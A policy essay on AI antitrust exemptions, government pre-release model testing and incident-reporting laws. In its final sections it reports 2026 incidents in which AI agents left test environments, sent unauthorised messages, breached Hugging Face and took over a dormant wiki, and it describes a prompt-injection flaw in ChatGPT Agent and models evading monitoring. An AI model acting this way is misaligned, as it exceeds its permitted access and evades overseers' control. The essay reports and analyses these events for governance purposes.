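The voluntary pause is legally the safest design that companies can adopt by themselves, but also the one they are least likely to keep. Felstead observes that the features that make a pause effective, namely commitment, notification, verification and consequences for defection, also prove that an agreement exists. The companies' legal position would improve if the delay were short, covered only the dangerous capability and ended when the model passed a test defined in advance. It would be much worse if the chief executives could extend the delay at will, or if the delay applied to products unrelated to the danger.

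### Existing protections and their gaps

The broadest existing protection for joint research is the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. It requires courts to judge joint research and testing under the rule of reason. Companies that notify the government of their project can also limit any damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. Joint work on ways to attack models to find their flaws would probably qualify.

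The law has several gaps, however. It protects people who make or perform "a contract", so it may not cover informal cooperation. It covers organisations that develop standards, but not the companies that take part in them. It also excludes agreements that restrict how a participant markets or distributes its products, so it probably doesn't protect a joint pause. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* suggests amending the law to allow pauses that demonstrably reduce a risk, under a process that is transparent, time-limited and open to review.

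The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, the law behind Automated Indicator Sharing, gives companies a full exemption from antitrust law, but only when they exchange a "cyber threat indicator or defensive measure" for cybersecurity purposes. A jailbreak that defeats a model's security controls arguably fits those words. Evidence that a model could help someone make a pathogen probably doesn't, because the danger is not to a computer system.

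This exemption is also temporary. Congress let the 2015 law lapse in the autumn of 2025, then revived it for short periods, the last running to September 30, 2026. Felstead described the exemption as already in place in March 2026. A company that wants to rely on it after September 30 needs to confirm that Congress has extended it again.

Companies can also ask the government about a specific plan before they carry it out. In a business review, the Justice Department says that it does not intend to sue, says that it will, or declines to answer. The FTC can issue advisory opinions. A favourable answer from either is useful, but the Justice Department can change its mind later, and neither agency can stop a state or a subscriber from suing. Felstead suggests that developers may have avoided business reviews because a refusal to answer would leave them more exposed.

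General guidance could help companies that don't want to submit their own plans to a prosecutor. The two agencies issued guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000 and withdrew them in December 2024. Under those guidelines, some collaborations were presumed lawful, for example when the partners together held no more than 20% of a market. That threshold would be of little use to the leading AI developers, so Felstead wants new guidelines to address AI safety directly. By June 2026 the agencies had opened a public inquiry into replacing the withdrawn guidelines, and several respondents asked for protection for safety work.

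A new statute would give the most certainty. The Law Reform Institute's draft Collaboration on Frontier Model Risks Act would exempt the exchange of "information or assistance" to prevent, investigate or reduce a risk from a frontier model. The Justice Department and the FTC could still ask a court to stop conduct that would be illegal without the exemption. Felstead supports the idea. The wording would protect a warning about a dangerous capability, but it is doubtful whether a promise to delay a product counts as "assistance".

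### The waiver dispute of 2026

The question became a public dispute on September 12, 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of AI progress. He conceded that some of this coordination would be "legally challenging" and would need government support. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that he asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let the companies hold safety talks, even without officials.

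Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, welcomed the proposal but said that safety work need not wait for a waiver. Three days after the essay, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been talking to Anthropic and Google about safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported that he compared the talks to safety cooperation between airlines. Altman and Amodei could both be right, because existing law lets rivals exchange most safety findings, but they take a serious legal risk if they agree to slow down together.

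On September 18, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, seeking to represent subscribers nationwide. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow development, which would make a subscription worth less. Their main evidence is Amodei's public essay and the approving public replies that Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind gave the same day. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several companies mentioned "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the government to support a global effort.

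The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself, Huamani reports. They also accept that companies may ask Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). This concession does little to weaken their case, since US law generally protects competitors who lobby the government together. To win, they would have to prove that the companies actually agreed on something. Proof that the companies had privately settled how long to hold back a model would be much stronger evidence than four executives praising the same idea in public. But the suit came six days after Felstead's essay, which shows that the essay's concern about private plaintiffs is realistic.

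Congress had already taken up a more limited exemption. A bill by Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in 2026. This gave the exemption a better chance of passing than it would have had alone, but Claims Journal still called the odds of any AI proposal passing before the end of the year slim. As Claims Journal describes it, the Banks-Schiff bill covers sharing information and would not authorise the slowdown that Amodei wants.

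The Trump administration dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to protect their business from competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360 describes the exemption they sought as broad, whereas Amodei had called for a narrow one. President Trump called existential fears about AI "a hoax".

Most of the antitrust experts whom the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, consulted in November also opposed an exemption, but for different reasons from the president's. In the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), one says that the rule of reason can handle legitimate cooperation, and another that Congress is unlikely to write a coherent exemption. Several would welcome guidance or quick replies to requests for business reviews. One warns against asking agencies to trade competition for safety, because *Professional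 Engineers* may forbid it and because advocates of other social goals would soon ask for the same treatment. The Chamber quotes its experts anonymously and gives no tally of their views, so the report is more useful for its arguments than as a poll.

By then Amodei was putting more weight on legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments, audits and limits on the speed of AI development, and describes steps that Anthropic has taken alone. Both routes largely avoid the antitrust problem, because a company that obeys a law or acts alone has not made an agreement with a rival.

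### Whether an exemption would protect incumbents

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry police itself and points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing down. A joint slowdown tends to preserve whatever ranking exists when it starts. Amodei's September essay lists as an advantage that developers would gain time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He presumably means that a careful company should not fall behind a careless one. But the fear of falling behind also makes companies improve their products, and antitrust law exists to preserve that pressure.

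Safety rules can do more direct damage to smaller rivals. *Anthropic Armageddon*, a Washington Examiner opinion article, compares the danger to drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that no generic drug can reach the market. The Supreme Court ruled on a real example in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988). Makers of steel electrical conduit had recruited 230 people to join a fire safety association and vote at its annual meeting. Their votes kept plastic conduit, a competing product, out of the association's electrical code. The steel makers had argued that plastic was a fire hazard, but the Court refused to shield them from antitrust liability.

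Amodei has responded to the charge that he seeks regulation that favours his company. Fortune (2026) reported that he argued in August that whether regulation helps incumbents depends on what it contains, and that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow down frontier companies. This is a reasonable defence of a law that exempts small developers. It is less convincing for a private agreement, because the leading companies would write the terms and smaller rivals would have no vote.

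The opposite claim, that legal doubt deters useful cooperation, relies heavily on company statements and legal reasoning. Anthropic told a US agency in 2024 that clearer antitrust rules would help determine "whether and how" developers can work together on safety standards. Yet the Frontier Model Forum's exchange, the joint tests by OpenAI and Anthropic, and the talks Lehane described all went ahead without an exemption. Legal doubt may still have made the companies more cautious than necessary, and outsiders cannot count the projects that lawyers stopped at the planning stage.

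These arguments support an exemption for sharing safety information more strongly than one for joint delays. Companies that share information about jailbreaks gain little power to exclude competitors, provided that newcomers can join, so an exemption would do customers little harm even if the lawyers' fears turn out to be exaggerated. A general permission to slow down together would be far more useful to companies that wanted to avoid competing.

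### Conditions for supervised talks

Opponents of an exemption don't necessarily oppose talks. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request "a ruse" but propose a structure for safety talks until Washington provides better leadership. Some of the Chamber's experts want agencies to use review letters to set limits on the talks as well as to reassure the companies. Felstead, who is more sympathetic to the companies, would tie any permission for a pause to specific triggers, such as a newly discovered dangerous capability, so that companies could not use it as a cover for ordinary collusion.

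US law already has a model for supervised talks, which Felstead mentions as a subject for further work. Under Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, the president can approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and a company that follows such an agreement can cite it as a defence against antitrust claims. A government official must chair the meetings that draft the agreement, and representatives of the Justice Department and the FTC must attend. The government must announce each meeting in advance and give both agencies a full transcript. The attorney general must also find that a less anticompetitive arrangement would not achieve the purpose. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used this procedure to let competing suppliers coordinate on medical equipment during the COVID-19 pandemic.

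Under these conditions, competition officials would attend AI developers' talks and could object to an agreement before it took effect. Some sessions would have to be closed to the public to keep working jailbreaks secret, but the officials would still see the record. The procedure also depends on a president who wants the talks to happen. The Trump administration rejected the companies' request for an exemption, although according to Amodei's November essay, the White House has since advocated placing independent evaluators inside AI companies.

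## How governments get access to models before release

Government testing raises fewer antitrust problems than talks between rivals, because each developer deals with the agency separately and makes no commitments to its competitors. Agencies in the US and Britain were already testing unreleased models when President Trump signed an executive order on such testing in June 2026, as CyberScoop noted. The order added another review, run largely by security agencies, and the White House has kept the review's rules private.

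### From the agreement to the public report

CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, announced testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. CAISI has since renegotiated both to match the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. On May 5, 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements are voluntary, so CAISI can't demand a model or delay its release.

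Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. If a model doesn't write an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) when asked, it may be unable to, or its safeguards may have stopped it. Testers can measure the ability on the version with reduced or removed safeguards, then attack the finished version to see how well its safeguards block that ability. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, where government specialists can use secret knowledge that they couldn't enter into a company's systems. Experts from other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI convenes.

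In December 2024, the two governments published the results of one such test, a joint evaluation of OpenAI's o1. The American testers gave o1 a set of 40 publicly available hacking challenges. It solved 45% of them, against 35% for the best of the older models used for comparison, a difference of only four challenges. Three of the challenges it solved were cryptography problems that none of the older models had solved. The testers warned that they had worked with limited time and resources.

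More recent tests are closer to a real attack. In July 2026 the two institutes assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, using tests that included ExploitBench, which gives a model a vulnerability and measures how often it develops a complete, working exploit. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares Kimi K3's success rate with those of other models and gives a 95% confidence interval for each, so readers can see which differences might be due to chance.

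The testers then tell the developer what they found, and the developer decides what to fix. In 2025, CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for a user. An attacker who combined them with hidden instructions to the agent could have taken over the session and impersonated the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

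By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models not yet released, but NIST's list of publications contains far fewer reports.

### The executive order of June 2, 2026

The order followed Anthropic's announcement in April that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. Officials disagreed about how much to ask of developers. A May draft gave the government up to 90 days of access to a model, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed version allows 30. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credits the shorter period to David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, who also kept the process voluntary when others wanted it mandatory.

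The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes a process with four steps:

1. Federal agencies develop classified benchmarks that measure how good a model is at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, determines the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
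2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building meets that definition.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". Rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and permitted use apply during this period.
4. The developer and the government select the trusted partners together. These organisations get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

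Under the order, the 30 days come before a model's release to trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as a review before public release. A developer that gives the government access to its model on September 1 could release it to those partners on October 1, and the order does not limit how long they may have it before everyone else.

The benchmarks measure only hacking. A model that was mediocre at hacking would not be covered under these benchmarks, even if it was unusually helpful to someone making a pathogen. CAISI could still examine it under its own agreements.

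The order expressly rules out using this section to require a licence or any other permission to release a model. It also gives nobody a right to sue the government, so if officials leaked a company's secrets, the company would have to rely on a contract or another law.

A separate part of the order creates an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, which AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can join voluntarily. It coordinates the search for software vulnerabilities, confirms them, and decides which to repair first. The Frontier Model Forum's exchange deals mainly with flaws in AI models, whereas the clearinghouse deals with flaws in the software that banks, hospitals and everyone else use. AI has made these software flaws much easier to find, so several companies may report the same one while a more dangerous one goes unrepaired. The order doesn't require participants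 to share what they find.

In August the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate AI-powered cyber defence. The Next Web described it as the companion to the testing framework. Its job of finding vulnerabilities is much like the one the order gives the clearinghouse.

### A framework without a published text

On August 3, 2026, a White House official said that the framework was complete but would not say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The official also gave no details of the metrics or of how the government would report the results, according to *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026).

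The White House showed the final text to invited companies the next day but did not let them scan or photograph it. Axios reported in September that the companies have largely had to rely on memory since.

Most public information about the framework comes from people who attended those meetings. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), they said the framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. It excludes open models. During the review, the government must keep models in high-security environments, limit which employees can use them and log who does. Officials from several offices take part. They encouraged companies to submit versions close to the final product, which makes the results more relevant but leaves less time to fix problems testers find.

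A month later, companies still didn't know exactly how to approach the government or who would review their models. One participant told Axios that the definition of a covered model relied on developers to recognise one when they were building it. The framework also had no process for reporting incidents publicly, although Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had recently disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems.

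The text was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, reported that outsiders did not know which models it covers or who has access to it. Meanwhile the government kept reorganising. In September, Trump told agencies to replace "AI" with "superintelligence" (Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*), and CAISI now publishes under the name CAISSI. The White House also announced an accord with the industry that month (Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). In October it announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton (Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). These changes do not show how many models the government has reviewed under the framework,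 or whether it kept to the 30 days.

### Which parts need to be secret

There are good reasons to classify the benchmarks. A realistic hacking test may contain working attacks on software still in use, or reveal which techniques American intelligence agencies know about. Leaked questions would also inflate the score of any model trained on them. The case for keeping the exact threshold secret is somewhat weaker, but a developer that knew the number could adjust a model to score just below it.

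These reasons don't apply to procedural rules, because an attacker learns nothing useful from how a developer applies, how long each step takes, which office decides or how a company can contest a result. The White House hasn't claimed the framework is classified. The official told Axios that even when things are unclassified, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

Procedure matters most when a secret test produces a wrong result. On a benchmark with 40 independent tasks and a threshold of 50%, a model that would solve 45% of such tasks in the long run has about a one-in-three chance of reaching the threshold by luck. With 400 tasks, the chance is less than 3%. A developer who hears only that its model is "covered" can't tell whether the test had 40 tasks or 400. The government could publish the minimum number of tasks, the margin of error and the conditions for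 a retest without revealing any questions.

The security reason for hiding the names of developers in the new process is weak, since CAISI names the five companies that have signed its agreements. The reason is stronger for trusted partners, because a small utility with early access to a powerful hacking model would be an attractive target for thieves. The government could still publish how many partners there are and how it selects them. This matters because early access lets a company repair its systems, or build products on the model, before its competitors can.

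Smaller developers have a related complaint. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that critics worry the government may be deciding who gets a head start. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* points out that a company officials did not brief may have to decide whether to join a process without having seen its rules. Many of these companies will probably fall outside the framework because their models are less advanced, but they can't confirm that without a definition of the models it covers.

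Aggregate results usually seem safe to publish. They could include the number of models tested, the number above the threshold, the average length of a review and the share of serious findings that the developer fixed before release. Yearly totals would be safer than quarterly ones, which might identify a single developer. CAISI already publishes a running count of its evaluations. The institutes' report on Kimi K3 is much more detailed and gives that model's hacking scores. Thieves could learn from a similar report that an unreleased American model was worth stealing, but that concern is much weaker once the model is on sale and anyone can test it.

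The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects to secrecy about the criteria, the companies, the trusted partners and the reasoning behind each outcome. This objection is too broad, because the criteria include the test questions, which should stay secret. Its objection to hidden reasoning is stronger, because the government can keep the details classified and still explain a decision in general terms, for example by stating that a model completed network attacks without human help.

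### How a voluntary process becomes compulsory

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026) describes a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. The controls forced both models off the market, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

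Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. According to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), the company said it did not believe such access "should become the long-term default" but considered it the best route to a wider release. In July the administration reportedly approved a broad launch.

The progressive Center for American Progress says the order resulted in licensing that is "voluntary" in name only. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, similarly argues that the order had in practice set up an involuntary system of preapproval. Just Security, however, argues that the president could not create a permit requirement without authority from a statute, and that courts would quickly stop an attempt to do so.

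That protection may not help much if the government has other ways to hurt a company that refuses to give it early access. Suppose cooperating delays a launch by 30 days, while refusing risks export controls that would keep the model off the market for 200 days. A company that cares only about lost sales will cooperate if it thinks the chance of those controls is above 15%, since 15% of 200 is 30. These numbers are invented, but a single dramatic use of export controls could easily push a company's estimate above that level.

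Developers can also face milder pressure to take part. The law firm Taft writes in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* that participation may become an industry norm. Customers or insurers might then distrust a model whose developer skipped the review, even if the government took no action.

The June cases show that officials can influence releases outside any published procedure. They are weaker evidence about the framework, which did not exist until August. The government may also have had good security reasons. The Center for American Progress concedes that the government's action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but notes that the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over a Pentagon contract. Without a published explanation, outsiders can't tell whether the government acted for security reasons or in retaliation.

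### Whether a tester can publish bad news

An institute that depends on voluntary access has a reason to soften its criticism. If it embarrasses a developer, that developer may provide its next model later, with less documentation or with the safeguards still in place. This doesn't prove that CAISI has softened any finding, and the ChatGPT Agent case shows that a flaw can be made public once the developer has fixed it. A flaw that the developer refuses to fix would be a much harder test of whether an institute will publish what it finds.

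CAISI also depends on the White House. In June officials told it to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented the order, though internal testing was to continue, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. This reportedly came amid concern that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Republican Senator Ted Budd asked the administration to let CAISI publish where possible, arguing that its research helps American developers of models and benchmarks (Office of Senator Budd (2026)).

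Since then, CAISI has listed evaluations only of Chinese models: Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and Kimi K3. The White House may have exempted foreign models from the pause, or may want to publicise the weaknesses of Chinese competitors. Another possible reason is that Z.ai released the weights of both GLM models, so CAISI can test them without the company's help and loses nothing by criticising them. The public list doesn't show which of these reasons apply, but American users have recently had less information from their government about American models than about Chinese ones.

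An agreement made before anyone knows the results could reduce the problem by settling what the institute will publish, when, and with what security redactions. It would not prevent an order from the White House, which only Congress could restrain.

### Mandatory testing and the power to block a release

In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a much stronger system in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He argues that transparency laws made sense while the risks were unclear, but that the hacking abilities of the Mythos model justify binding rules. He bases his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground unsafe aircraft. A qualified third party would test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three.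 The government could block or reverse a release if the risk was unacceptable.

| | CAISI agreements | June 2026 order | Amodei's proposal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participation | Voluntary | Voluntary | Mandatory above a computing threshold |
| Risks tested | National security risks | Hacking | Hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, automated research |
| Tester | CAISI, with other agencies | Several federal offices, using classified benchmarks | A government agency or authorised private organisations |
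| Power to stop a release | None | None | Yes, limited to the four risks |

If testing were mandatory, the tester would no longer depend on developers' goodwill, because a developer could not withhold its next model after a harsh report. Mandatory testing would also cover dangers that the order's benchmarks do not measure. With the computing threshold, a developer knows before training whether the rule applies, but the threshold would have to fall as companies learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power.

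The most serious objection is that whoever can block a model's release could abuse that power. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that officials could hold a model back until the company changed answers the officials disliked. It considers CAISI's voluntary tests sufficient. The Center for American Progress fears similar abuse under the current system. For example, a president could give one political party early access to a new model before an election, or delay a model to help a competitor in which his family has invested.

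Amodei accepts that the danger is real and wants protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. He also concedes that regulators often lack the information to judge complicated trade-offs well. A wrong result would harm a developer far more under his proposal than under the order as written, so the margin of error and the right to a retest would matter more.

*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes the order as unfinished groundwork for a mandatory system because it creates a government benchmark for deciding when a model has become dangerous. The benchmark would need to cover more than hacking before it could support Amodei's version of that system. Developers would also need a way to challenge results they can't fully see. For example, courts could let lawyers with security clearances examine the evidence.

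The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict a model. Any restriction would have to be disclosed and would be subject to court review, and Congress might also be able to vote to overturn it. Such a law would make the government's power over releases explicit, but it could still leave developers better protected than they were in June.

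## How incidents and risk assessments are reported to authorities

Developers can choose whether to take part in American government testing, but some laws require them to report incidents to an authority. These laws have to define which events trigger a report, the deadline, the recipient and the report's contents. They also have to define what the recipient does next and how much the public learns. California, New York and the European Union differ on these points. Several incidents in 2026, in which AI agents left their test environments or entered other organisations' systems, show where each law has gaps.

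### Which events trigger a report

California's law SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of "critical safety incident" that a developer must report:

- Someone steals, changes or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which are enough to run it), and this results in death or injury.
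- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
- A model uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

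These thresholds are high. SB 53 would not require a developer to report the theft of a frontier model's weights unless the theft caused harm. Only the fourth category covers events that have not yet harmed anyone.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same four categories and computing threshold. The EU AI Act sets a much lower threshold for harm. A single death can be a serious incident, as can serious damage to health, property or the environment. The reporting duty applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The EU's code of practice adds serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of model weights.

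| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Duties since August 2, 2025; fines since August 2, 2026 |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has reason to believe, that an incident occurred | "Without undue delay"; the code allows 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm |
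| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | Same | No separate deadline |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Risk assessments | Summaries for internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Same, but the office must agree to another schedule | Under the code, a full report on each model by the time of its release |
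| Redactions | Allowed in published documents for trade secrets, security, public safety or legal reasons; the developer must explain them and keep the original for five years | Same | Under the code, the AI Office gets the full report unless national security law forbids it; public summaries can omit sensitive details |
| Public-records requests | Incident reports and internal-use risk summaries are exempt | Same | Authorities must protect confidential information |
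| Regular public information | Anonymised yearly report from January 1, 2027 | Anonymised yearly report from January 1, 2028 | No duty to publish incident reports |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

When a reporting deadline starts can matter more than how long it is. California gives developers 15 days from when they discover an incident. Under New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the 72 hours can begin as soon as the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so it can't gain time by delaying its own conclusion.

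The penalties also differ greatly. California could fine a developer with yearly revenue of $20 billion at most $1 million, whereas the EU could fine it up to $600 million. Both state laws also limit these penalties to "large" developers, those with yearly revenue above $500 million. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must also report incidents, but can't be fined under either law if it doesn't.

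### What the authority receives and can do

On both the California and New York forms, developers give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies and a short description, and state whether it involved internal use of a model. They may add information later, but neither law requires them to explain the cause or describe the fix.

The EU's code of practice calls for much more, including the chain of events, an analysis of the causes and the developer's response. Companies that sign it promise an initial report within the deadline, an update at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. In remarks quoted by The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that "incident reports are not just a tick-box" and asked for precision about the planned remedies.

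The staged approach addresses one of the Frontier Model Forum's objections to reporting laws. The Forum warns that a short deadline leads to unreliable reports if developers are expected to have found the root cause by then. California and New York avoid this problem by requiring very little information, but their agencies may never learn the cause.

The authorities' powers to follow up also differ. California's Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports, but SB 53 gives it no power to inspect their systems or order repairs. Only the state's attorney general can sue for a penalty. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds it unclear what consequences these reports will have. New York's office can write further rules, such as requiring more information after an incident, and charges large developers for its running costs. The EU's AI Office can demand documents and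 evaluate models itself.

The same difference affects risk assessments. The two American agencies get summaries of what a developer has concluded about the dangers of using its own models internally. Without the test data behind a summary, an agency can't easily check whether it omits an unfavorable result. The laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but they can't be enforced until someone discovers that a statement is misleading.

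### What the public learns

SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests because they could contain information that endangers the public or hampers the response to an incident. The state may share the reports with lawmakers, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. According to CalMatters (2025), even the shared copies may omit what a company calls a trade secret.

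This reason is convincing while a flaw remains unfixed, but the exemption has no end date. It also covers the whole report, including facts that would not help an attacker, such as how long the developer took to notice the incident.

California's first yearly incident report is due on January 1, 2027, according to the state's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. It must combine and anonymise the incidents. Because there are so few frontier developers, readers may still guess which company an entry describes. Removing enough detail to prevent that would leave other developers little to learn from.

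### Who was told about the 2026 incidents

The dates of OpenAI's actions in the table below come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Foo (2026) reported for Reuters on the companies' briefings to the Commission. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* covers a separate case, in which OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring and wrote about 18,000 posts on it.

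| Date in 2026 | Who learned what | Legal duty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | A team inside OpenAI sees an agent sending unauthorised messages and reaching the internet | None cited |
| July 5 | OpenAI's security team opens an internal incident without understanding what the earlier signs meant | None cited |
| July 16 | Hugging Face tells the public about an attack by an unknown party | None cited |
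| July 19–20 | OpenAI's monitoring raises an alert, and the company links the activity to Hugging Face | None cited |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells Hugging Face and the public | None cited |
| July 30 | Anthropic tells the public that its models hacked three companies during tests | None cited |
| By July 31 | Both companies have briefed the European Commission | Officials called these briefings, not formal reports |
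| August 26 | OpenAI publishes a technical report; METR and Redwood Research publish an independent one | Voluntary |
| September 5 | OpenAI confirms the wiki incident after outside researchers discover it | Voluntary |
| Later in September | The Commission confirms that OpenAI has filed an incident report about the wiki | Not specified, though the AI Act requires reports of serious incidents |
| October | The AI Office sends both companies requests for information | The Commission can fine companies for incomplete answers |

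Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* counts the ten days from the intrusion on July 11. According to OpenAI's dates, eight days passed before its monitoring raised an alert, and the company told Hugging Face the day after making the connection. If the reporting period had started on July 20, the deadlines would have been July 23 in New York, July 25 under the code of practice and August 4 in California. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly before all three dates, so a shorter deadline would have made little difference.

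Better detection would have helped more. OpenAI had not applied its monitoring of models' written reasoning to these tests. It later found that the current version of that monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. One team had seen the signs in late May, but the people handling the July incident didn't grasp their significance. A court applying New York's rule may therefore have to decide whose knowledge counts as the company's.

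The problem in the wiki case was the definition of an incident. Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders knew about the episode weeks before the company confirmed it. OpenAI said it had treated the episode as a case of misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions), similar to others it had already shared, rather than a security incident. It called for a standard for reporting such cases and promised a disclosure framework within weeks. The code of practice sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but the wiki episode fits neither category neatly. OpenAI may have been slow to admit an embarrassing failure, but it was right that such cases need a reporting standard.

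Some incidents happened in tests that outsiders ran. According to Reuters, OpenAI disclosed in August that a mistake by Irregular, an outside testing company, had let its agents connect to the internet. Another incident happened during an evaluation by UK AISI, which had deliberately given the agents internet access. A rule limited to models escaping from an isolated environment would not cover that case. Both state laws avoid this problem by requiring developers to report any critical safety incident involving their models, whoever ran the test.

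### Whether the laws covered these incidents

Nobody died in the Hugging Face attack, and the known damage was far below $1 billion, so the attack could only fall under SB 53's fourth category, deception that subverts a developer's controls. OpenAI's models got around the controls that isolated them and communicated through unauthorised channels. The test was meant to measure hacking ability, not to provoke deception, so the law's exception for tests that do so probably doesn't apply. But a lawyer could still argue that the models evaded controls without deceiving anyone, or that the episode didn't show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI made the second argument harder by calling the attack a "warning shot".

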